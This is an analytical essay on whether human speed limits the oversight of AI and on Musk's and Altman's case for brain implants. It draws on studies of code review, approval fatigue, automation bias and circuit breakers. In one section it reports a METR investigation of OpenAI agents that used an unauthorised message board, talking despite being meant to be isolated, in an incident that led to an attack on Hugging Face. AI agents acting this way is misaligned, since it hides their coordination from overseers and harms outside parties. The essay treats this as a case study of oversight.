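# Human speed as the weak link in overseeing AI, and whether people should connect their brains to it

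## The argument for connecting people to AI, and the terms it uses

A brain–computer interface is a device that records brain activity to control a machine, stimulates the brain to deliver information, or does both. Engineers and surgeons develop these devices mainly for people with paralysis and other neurological conditions. AI systems write, calculate and communicate far faster than people do, and some technologists argue that people will lose control of AI, or no longer have any part in what it does, unless they link their brains to it. The best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who in 2016 founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants.

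Musk made the argument in February 2017 at the World Government Summit in Dubai. He expected biological and digital intelligence to merge more closely, and thought this was mostly a matter of bandwidth, the speed of the connection between a person's brain and their digital self, "particularly output". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk says humans need to merge with machines* gives his figures as a trillion bits per second for computers communicating and about 10 for a person typing on a phone. ITPro's *Elon Musk* gives the same two numbers but describes 10 bits per second as the most that people can *process*. A faster connection might help if people only send information that slowly, but the benefit is much less clear if they also think at roughly that rate, as some neuroscientists hold.

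A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, such as heads or tails on a fair coin. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and picking one of N takes log₂ N. Predictable messages carry fewer bits than their length suggests. A reader who has seen "brai", for example, learns almost nothing from the "n". It is therefore easy to compare bit rates that measure different things. The figure of a trillion bits per second between computers includes everything sent along the line, useful or not, whereas Musk's figure of 10 for a person is closer to a count of the choices the person makes. Most of the argument depends on the information rate, meaning the bits per second that affect the outcome of a task, which the trillion figure does not measure.

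Musk's figure for human communication speed has also varied. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day, since a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in it (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). Tokens are the short chunks of text that language models read and write, and a token usually carries more than one bit, so the calculation mixes units, but the result is about the right size. If a word carries ten bits, which is a generous estimate, a person would need to speak 8,640 words to average one bit per second, or roughly an hour of steady talk at 150 words a minute. However, an average over a whole day, sleep included, is a poor guide to how fast someone can respond when something is going wrong. By September 2026 Musk was speaking of a human peak of about 100 bits per second, according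 to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Since at least 2024 he has used the same comparison to illustrate these numbers, saying that for an AI, talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree.

Musk told Fridman that Neuralink's users might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in perhaps five years. That would still be a million times slower than the trillion bits per second he gives for machines. The argument for implants must therefore be that a far lower rate would be enough for some purpose, not that people could keep pace with machines. Musk doesn't name that rate in any of these statements.

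### Control and usefulness

He gives two purposes for a high-bandwidth interface. In Dubai, he said it "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", according to Fortune.

The control problem is how people can keep directing an AI much smarter than they are. Newsweek reported that Musk compared the arrival of such a system to a visit from super-intelligent aliens, and suggested merging with it as one way to keep it under control. The usefulness problem is what would remain for people to do. In the same speech, Musk expected self-driving vehicles to put 12 to 15 per cent of the workforce out of a job within about twenty years, and thought governments would have to pay everyone a basic income. *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017), an account by the event's organiser, the World Government Summit, reports that he asked what meaning people would find if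 nobody needed their labour, which he considered the harder problem.

A connection could serve one of these aims and fail the other. A guard who can halt a factory line but does nothing else has some control but little usefulness. A person wired into an AI could be useful without having any control, if the AI draws on the person's knowledge and taste but the person has no say in what it does.

Much of what Musk has said since Dubai concerns human usefulness. "Even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind," he said at Neuralink's launch event in July 2019, as Verdict reported, and he hoped that a good enough interface would let people "go along for the ride". This scenario assumes that control has already gone well enough, and it would make people passengers. His remark about the tree also assumes a well-meaning AI, which would still get bored waiting for people to finish their sentences.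 When Fridman asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans, Musk suggested that they might serve as a "source of will", with human drives providing the goals and machines working out how to satisfy them.

The reasoning behind the control aim appears in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, Tim Urban's 2017 account of the company on Wait But Why, which draws on conversations with Musk. The Question Concerning Technology (2017), a blog critical of the project, quotes its central sentence: "If we achieve tight symbiosis, AI wouldn't be 'other'—it would be you". The control problem would then disappear, because nobody needs to supervise what is already part of them. This argument depends on whether the combined being would want what the person wanted.

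In the interview behind Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk also made a political argument for spreading intelligence widely, so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on it. He warned that people might end up like gorillas, which humans have confined to small parts of the world. That comparison is about intelligence rather than speed of communication, since humans could still confine gorillas that signaled a thousand times faster.

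Musk himself now sounds doubtful that humans will stay in control of AI. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that it was hard to imagine the chimpanzee in charge, according to *Elon Musk*, an article in the Hungarian daily Népszava. *Elon Musk on AI* (Garcia, 2026), a newsletter commentary on the same interview, reports that he thinks humans will probably not be in control within ten years. Yet two months later, according to 每经网, he said that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment of people and machines. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Perhaps what remains of his aim of control is the idea that people who can tell an AI more about what they want have a better chance of getting it.

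### Altman's merge and Licklider's symbiosis

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reached a similar conclusion in *The Merge*, a short essay from December 2017. His argument is about rivalry and hardly mentions speed of communication. He argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so the best outcome is probably a single team whose members care about one another. The alternative he sees is that humanity acts as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts up a larger one, and then fades into a side branch of evolution.

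Altman uses "merge" loosely. He writes that it could mean electrodes in the brain, or everyone just becoming very close friends with a chatbot. He thinks it has already started, because phones tell people what to do and feeds determine how they feel, through algorithms that no single person understands any longer. These examples describe a loss of control, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to stay in charge by merging. Within days of the essay, Hudson (2017) also objected that it assumes the machines will want to bring people with them. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* describes Altman's brain-interface company, Merge Labs, as a direct rival to Neuralink, valued at $850 million before it had fully launched. *Humanity's Next Leap*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, cites Altman and looks to an accelerated fusion of people and machines to preserve humanity's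 "collective grasp on the world".

The argument goes back to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He hoped that brains and computers would before long be "coupled together very tightly" and would think as no human brain had ever thought. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines did the routine work in between. In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs or instructing an assistant how to plot them. He acknowledged that a sample of one was inadequate.

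Licklider anticipated Musk's complaint when he called men "noisy, narrow-band devices". He also saw the mismatch of speeds, but his concern was that a computer of 1960 was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person, so he wanted it to divide its time among many. He also called for better memory, programming languages, and input and output equipment. None of his remedies required surgery. He did not expect the partnership to be permanent, and was willing to concede that machines would one day do most of the thinking by themselves. He guessed that, after five years of development, the partnership might run for 10, 15 or 500 years. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

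### What an interface does

*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), a philosophical survey of AI and human enhancement, classifies brain–computer interfaces by where they sit and which way information flows. Some use electrodes surgically implanted in the head. Others detect brain activity from outside the skull, for instance by electroencephalography (EEG), which can use electrodes in a cap or headband. Implants give clearer readings but carry more risk, including infection, bleeding and brain damage. Most interfaces only record brain activity. Two-way devices also stimulate the brain with electric current, and were still in research and development when the survey was written.

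*The Merge*, Vance's cover story for *LIFE*, describes how Neuralink's first human patient, Noland Arbaugh, received an implant that records from his brain. An accident in 2016 had paralysed him from the neck down. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a round piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The electrodes record the electrical signals of nearby neurons. A decoder, which is software and usually a trained neural network, turns these signals into commands, so that when Arbaugh thinks of where the cursor should go, it goes there. He sees the result on an ordinary screen.

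A direct connection here means a link between a person and an AI system that runs through such an interface instead of through the senses, hands or voice, so Altman's friendship with a chatbot would not count. The connection can be partial. In Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*, a hostile piece, DJ Seo of Neuralink describes a user who addresses a language model "at the speed of thought" and hears the answer through earphones. Only the user's half of that exchange goes through the interface. A merger is a direct connection so close that its advocates expect the person and the AI to work as one agent.

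Interface capacity is the number of neural signals that a device can record or stimulate. The implant that Neuralink presented in 2019 had more than 3,000 electrodes, but that number alone does not determine the user's information rate. If 3,000 channels all help to steer one cursor, the user produces only as many bits as are contained in the choices they make with it.

Erler and Müller also distinguish tools from enhancements. A tool takes over a task, as a calculator does when it multiplies large numbers without making its owner any better at arithmetic. An enhancement changes how the person functions. Erler and Müller note that some philosophers would dispute this distinction. An implanted link to an AI might be either. If the AI does the work and the person only receives the result a little sooner, the link works like a tool, and the usefulness problem is nearly unchanged.

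### Oversight and its weakest link

Oversight of AI means that people understand what an AI system does and can correct or stop it in time. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own, change the company's software. An engineer receives a record of each change, reads it, works out what the change will do and decides whether to accept it. If she objects, she sends a correction, and the agent has to obey it. The weakest link in a chain of steps like this is the step whose speed or reliability limits the whole chain.

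The slowest step limits how many changes the engineer can oversee. If the agent makes 100 changes an hour, the display can show 50 and the engineer can judge 10, then she oversees 10 an hour, and a better display doesn't raise that number. Latency, the delay between an event and the response to it, is the sum of the delays at each step, so shortening any of them helps somewhat, and the slowest step has the most room for improvement. If the steps fail independently, their chances of success multiply. Three steps that work 99%, 99% and 60% of the time make a chain that works about 59% of the time, and perfecting the first two raises that to 60%.

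Widening a link therefore does little unless it is the weakest one, so Musk's emphasis on output is puzzling as far as control is concerned. An order to stop takes a single bit, and most of the engineer's effort goes into taking in and understanding the record before she sends anything. Output matters more when people have to explain in detail what they want, which is the case Musk's remark about alignment fits. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Verdict in 2019 that the eyes already take in information incredibly fast, and that most people can speak, type or write as fast as they can think, so he doubted that a faster link was possible or needed.

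The engineer's review can fail in at least three ways. She may be too slow to stop a change that takes effect within a second, even though she would have spotted the fault given an afternoon. She may be unable to understand the change because it rests on reasoning she could not follow in a month. Or she may be misled by a description that is false, or that is true but leaves out the part that matters, so that she understands what she reads but approves a change different from the one she has in mind.

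One way to distinguish slowness, deception and lack of comprehension is to ask what would correct the reviewer's judgment. If unlimited time would, the problem is speed. If she would also need a complete and true account of what the agent did, the earlier account misled her. If she would still be lost with both, she lacks comprehension. Real cases will often involve more than one of these problems. For example, a reviewer who is short of time relies on summaries, and if the AI writes them, it can deceive her more easily. But the problems need different remedies. A faster connection at least addresses slowness. It has no obvious effect on comprehension, and whether it helps against deception depends on what the AI sends through it.

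### The argument in six premises

Musk and Altman have never laid the argument out in full, as far as their best-known statements go, and Erler and Müller remark that the details of the proposed augmentation are much less clear than the ambition. To get from slow human speech to the conclusion that people should connect their brains to AI, one needs something like this:

1. Human speed limits oversight. AI systems act too fast for people to follow them and correct them in time.
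2. The limit lies in the connection (eyes, ears, hands and voice) and not in the brain behind it.
3. An implant can widen the connection enough to matter, and can do so before it is too late.
4. A person connected in this way would stay in control, so that the decisions would still be their own.
5. Nothing less invasive would do. Slowing the AI down would not be enough, for example, and neither would AI-assisted oversight, the use of AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems.
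6. The added dangers, from surgery to hacking, are worth accepting.

The control aim needs all six premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise a four in five chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument only about a one in four chance. The premises are not fully independent, though. For example, a device that delivered an enormous information rate would be evidence about the brain as well as about the implant.

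When the goal is to keep people useful rather than to oversee AI, the first premise becomes the claim that slow communication is what will make people superfluous. This is not obvious, because an AI that does every job better would leave people idle however fast they could talk to it. The second premise stays the same. The third becomes harder to meet in one respect, because a supervisor has to catch the mistakes that matter, but a worker with an implant has to add something to what the AI would achieve alone, and that gets harder as the AI improves.

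The usefulness aim needs the fourth premise, that the connected person is in control, if one accepts Musk's own answer that people would contribute as a source of will. They contribute nothing in that role if nobody carries out their will. Without Musk's answer, the premise looks dispensable, since a passenger need not steer.

The fifth premise involves different alternatives here, such as Musk's own suggestion of a basic income, or Walsh's advice to cultivate human strengths such as emotional and social intelligence instead of competing with machines on speed. The sixth premise differs in how many people would need to be connected. For control, a few connected supervisors might be enough, and the futurologist Ian Pearson told Verdict that "at least some humans" need direct access to the same intelligence as the smartest AI. But everyone who wanted to remain useful would need the operation,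 because usefulness cannot be delegated.

Altman's version hardly uses the first two premises, because he worries about a conflict of interests, which could arise even between parties that communicate at the same speed. It relies instead on a premise similar to the fourth, that joining people to AI would give the two a common interest. If a close friendship with a chatbot can count as a successful merge, his version doesn't need the fifth premise.

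## Where human speed already limits the oversight of AI

Suppose a task needs seven hours of work and then one hour of review by a colleague, and an AI system cuts the seven hours to six minutes. The task now takes 1.1 hours instead of 8, and review makes up about 91 per cent of that time. Doubling the reviewer's speed would previously have saved half an hour out of eight. Now it would cut the total from 1.1 hours to 0.6, while making the AI even faster would save six minutes at most. Speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part takes, a limit computer engineers know as Amdahl's law.

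The AI also doesn't have to wait for the reviewer. If it finishes a task every six minutes, it creates ten hours of review work every hour. The organisation can let the work pile up, find nine more reviewers, or have its one reviewer check less of it. The first two options preserve oversight but cause delays or cost money, while the third keeps the speed by reducing oversight. Whether human speed limits oversight in such cases, as the first premise claims, therefore depends partly on what the organisation is willing to give up.

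### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company that faced this choice. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the engineers a target of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

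By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI may not have caused all of this increase. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after that point. To account for trends that affected everyone, they also compared these developers with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5.

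The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The requests also became longer, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
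| human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost all of the decline in the share of pull requests reviewed by people was in reviews with comments. People commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but they couldn't keep up with the growth in the total, so the share they commented on fell from two fifths to a fifth.

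The time within which 90 per cent of merged changes were finished rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell again. For changes that received a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure recovered because the company sent fewer changes through this kind of careful review.

It is less clear that the company lost anything. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were somewhat more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change, but the likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost as much, so they seem to have been busier in general. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss some defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain. The reversal rate is also a limited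 measure of how well people oversee AI, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing it. A low rate is reassuring about obvious faults, but it is little evidence about unwanted behavior that nobody has noticed.

The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on it. Other companies may see smaller increases in output and less strain on their reviewers.

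Reading speed was probably not the main constraint. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, both before and after the target, and anyone can read more than that. Reviewers at this company were mostly developers with their own code to write, and the target counted their own output. A reviewer who could read twice as fast might well have used the time saved to write more pull requests of her own.

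Human reading speed may be starting to limit scientific peer review too. The position paper *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) says that a single author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a whole reviewing cycle. It offers this as an observation and gives no counts. Reviewers used to treat length and good prose as signs of effort, but authors can now use AI to produce both with almost no effort. Kostakos expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers.

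### Approving without reading

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably for routine, harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The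 refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and people may take more care with their own files. Low stakes are a harder explanation to support for the decline during a session, since the stakes were the same throughout. But the decline could partly reflect a change in who was responding, because people who click quickly see more requests and so account for more of the later responses.

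Many users have stopped approving each step an AI agent takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and the company's agents. It found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They appear to have moved from checking every action in advance to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

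Watching an agent instead of approving each command may be a better use of people's attention, but it makes timing more important. The agent no longer waits for them, so they have to notice a problem before it has done the damage. Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months, and few people will watch a screen attentively for that long.

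### When experts follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since found it in medicine. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The experimenters wrote the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the study shows how radiologists respond to bad advice, not how often a real product would give it.

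Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Doctors whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received unaltered recommendations.

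People also commonly make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer and then saw advice, which some of them believed came from an AI. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The rates of automation bias were only 9.0 and 3.9 per cent. However, the experiment measured automation bias only in people who had already given an answer. Reviewers of AI work usually see the machine's suggestion first, so they have no earlier answer to defend.

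*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help in ordinary practice with the notes of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying what the chatbot wrote. It doesn't show that they would have caught a serious error, because nobody planted any.

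These studies show that a human check can fail badly even when the checker is an expert and the material is only a few pages long. Together, though, they make it hard to say that people generally trust machines too much.

### Does the human make the result better?

A person's speed at reviewing an AI's work matters less if the review makes the work worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

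*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the average combines two very different results. People and AI together outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in making decisions and the gains in creating content. It also reports that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, so a reader in 2024 could reasonably have hoped that the loss was disappearing.

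Newer experiments show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text and makes images, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Since the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, it probably misses the newest AI systems.

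If an AI is better than its reviewer at a task, a reviewer who works faster may only make more bad corrections per hour. This is a serious problem for the idea that speed is what oversight lacks. However, the experiments mostly measure average performance, and improving that isn't the main purpose of oversight. A reviewer who makes typical results slightly worse could still be worth having if she prevents one disaster in ten thousand cases. Experiments with a few dozen tasks per person can't detect that. They also generally use AI systems that are trying to help, but oversight exists partly because an AI system might not be.

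Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They describe this as a pattern to test, not an established cause. If it holds, organisations would do better to give people the parts they are good at than to have them check everything the AI does.

### Seventy thousand messages

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used an unauthorised message board during an incident that led to an attack on the company Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, helped to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files posted between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July.

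If these messages averaged 100 words, which is only an assumption, they would total seven million words. One person reading at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute would need about 486 hours, or twelve working weeks, to read them. The agents posted them in a little over five days. To read every message as it arrived, about four people would have had to read nonstop, or about a dozen in eight-hour shifts.

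Besides the messages, the investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable, and they used roughly $400,000 worth of AI model credits.

The total probably exaggerates how much someone would have had to read to notice the problem. The agents had posted over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one. At the same assumed length, one person could have read a thousand in about seven hours, and would hardly have needed to read them all to see that agents meant to be isolated from each other were talking. Reconstructing everything that happened is much more work than noticing that something is wrong. To notice, someone has to be looking in the right place, and faster reading helps with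 that only by letting them look in more places.

### Markets that outran their traders

Automated trading programs were reacting faster than people in financial markets well before AI agents existed. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, while these programs can respond in well under a thousandth of a second.

The best-known example of what can go wrong is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index of American shares was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. It regained most of the sudden loss within about twenty minutes. A joint report by the two US market regulators describes fourteen seconds in which high-frequency trading firms bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but ended up with only about 200 more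 contracts than before. They were largely passing the same contracts back and forth while the price fell.

One second later, the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in those contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover. The software applied a rule that people had written in advance, without anyone at the exchange making the decision at the time.

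Such a rule is called a circuit breaker. US exchanges introduced market-wide ones after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, trading stops for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, stops again at 13 per cent, and ends for the day at 20 per cent. The 7 per cent rule halted trading four times in March 2020. A fifteen-minute halt gives people time to find out what has happened and decide what to do. The five-second pause in 2010 was too short for that, and seems to have worked mainly by letting other buyers, human or automated, return to the market.

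Circuit breakers only respond to conditions their designers expected. In 2010 the first market-wide threshold was a 10 per cent fall, which the flash crash didn't reach, and regulators later added separate limits for individual shares. A market is also easier to protect than most places where AI agents work, because prices provide a single number that everyone agrees on and the exchange can stop all trading at once. It is much less obvious what number should trigger a stop when an AI agent is rewriting a company's software.

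On 1 August 2012, a mistake in installing new software caused the broker Knight Capital's system to send millions of unintended orders to the market. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading opened, and nobody acted on them. As the losses mounted, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the servers where it was working properly, which made things worse.

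Forty-five minutes is plenty of time to switch a system off, but Knight's staff didn't understand what had gone wrong and had no procedure for stopping everything while they found out.

### Delay, volume and comprehension

People can be too slow in two ways. They may react too late when events are over in seconds (latency), or they may have more material than they can get through (volume). Adding people helps with volume but not with latency. A hundred readers could get through METR's 70,000 messages in about five hours, but a hundred traders watching the same screen would react no sooner than one. Comprehension is a separate problem, and adding readers doesn't solve it if none of them understands the material.

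By this test, the problem in the flash crash was latency, and the problem on the message board and at the software company was volume. The software company, though, could have gotten more review by asking its developers to spend more time on it. Knight Capital's staff had at least a few minutes, so their problem was mainly comprehension. The pooled experiments on people working with AI also suggest a problem of comprehension, because when the AI is better at a task than the person, the person often can't tell which of its answers to change.

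The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment don't fit any of the three. They were short and clearly dangerous, and they stayed on the screen until the tester answered, so testers could take as much time as they wanted. The testers' attention failed after many requests that didn't need it. A faster reader would get through the harmless requests sooner but would be just as bored.

The radiologists are a harder case. They could rate most mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, so they presumably had the knowledge to rate the others. More time might have helped them, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in the examination of tissue samples, notes that the effect of time pressure seems to vary with the task. There is better evidence that people check less when checking is harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*,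 a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment that bears more directly on the argument for implants. In it, 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. This gives some support to Musk's emphasis on output, because it suggests that people oversee AI less well when correcting it is laborious. But the extra effort was probably a few more clicks or keystrokes, which a better-designed screen could also save. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections, and it isn't obvious that any interface would change that.

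The first premise therefore holds in some places, for largely unrelated reasons. People are too slow to intervene in a market that collapses in seconds, and one person can't read everything that a thousand agents write. In several of the other cases, the person had enough time and still approved the wrong thing. Faster human communication would help only where people are too slow, and even there it would have to be a great deal faster.

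### Work that can wait

Human review is slow, but losing it would matter because it still finds problems that AI misses. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on most of the same parts of each paper as the human panel (83.0 per cent), but agreed with it on only 46.3 per cent of the specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also repeated one another much more than the human reviewers did, so adding another AI reviewer is cheap but contributes less that is new than adding another person would. The human panels missed things too, since 81.8 per cent of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct.

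Scientists who received such reviews had a similar impression. AAAI, a large AI conference, tried out AI reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of the authors and reviewers, in which nearly half (49.4 per cent) agreed that the AI review had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, and 14.0 per cent disagreed. A majority still found the AI reviews useful, and many respondents wanted both kinds. These are opinions, and some come from authors judging reviews of their own papers.

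Peer review also doesn't need to be quick. It normally takes weeks or months, and a paper that an AI wrote in an hour does no harm while it waits. The same is true of much of what AI agents produce. Anthropic mentions that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight that return finished changes for its engineers to review by morning. As long as the changes can't take effect until an engineer accepts them, latency isn't a problem, and she keeps the same control even if the agent worked a hundred times faster than she could have. She still has to deal with the volume of changes.

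How much work can wait in this way depends on how much of it people can undo. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 study only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, and about 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. The first figure suggests that people could concentrate on the irreversible actions and let the rest through, but 0.8 per cent of a million actions is still 8,000. Someone also has to identify the irreversible ones correctly beforehand, and a long series of steps can do lasting harm even if each of them looks reversible.

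People also seem to review better when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of individual requests but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans it presents for approval. Plans take longer to read than single commands, so reading time doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. People may reject plans more often because they have opinions about what the plans cover.

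Waiting for human review slows work down, even when it is safe to wait. Anthropic says that among its business customers, those who let the automated check replace their own approval complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. A company that insists on human review may lose business to one that doesn't, and the software company's target put this pressure on its own reviewers. People could take the time to properly review much of the work that AI agents now do if their competitors did the same. Deliberately slowing AI down is one way to arrange that. In much rarer cases, such as the seconds in which a market crashes, no agreement among competitors would give a person enough time. In those cases, a link to the brain would have to offer an advantage over a rule that a machine can apply at once.

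## Whether the limit lies in the connection or in the brain

A direct connection would speed up a slow reviewer only if her eyes, hands or voice are slowing her down. Musk thinks they are, and told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2018 that communicating through the fingers is too slow. But if she thinks about as slowly as she types, a faster link would be idle most of the time.

The most detailed case for a slow brain is *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), in which Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that people perceive, act and imagine at about 10 bits per second. Meister wanted basic numbers for an introductory class and found that nobody had worked this one out, according to The New York Times (2024). Zheng, his graduate student, did not believe the result at first. She told Caltech Magazine, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed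 of Thought*, that she then went through basically every example from the past century.

### Counting only what matters to the task

It is hard to say how much information a movement contains, because the answer depends on how finely the movement is measured. An observer who measures a toe scratch in microns will count more bits than one who measures it in centimetres. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by considering only people doing a specific task. In typing, pressing a different key counts as a different action because it changes the text, while holding a key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 counts as noise because it doesn't.

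Their formula starts from entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify which action a person takes:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of each possible action a. They then subtract the part that has nothing to do with the task:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. If a typist copies a manuscript without mistakes, the manuscript determines every keystroke, so H(A|C) is zero and all of the entropy counts.

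An advanced typist copies about 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits and the typist would reach 47 bits per second. But English is very predictable. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about 1 bit, which gives:

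2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister described the same result to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, by saying that a typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

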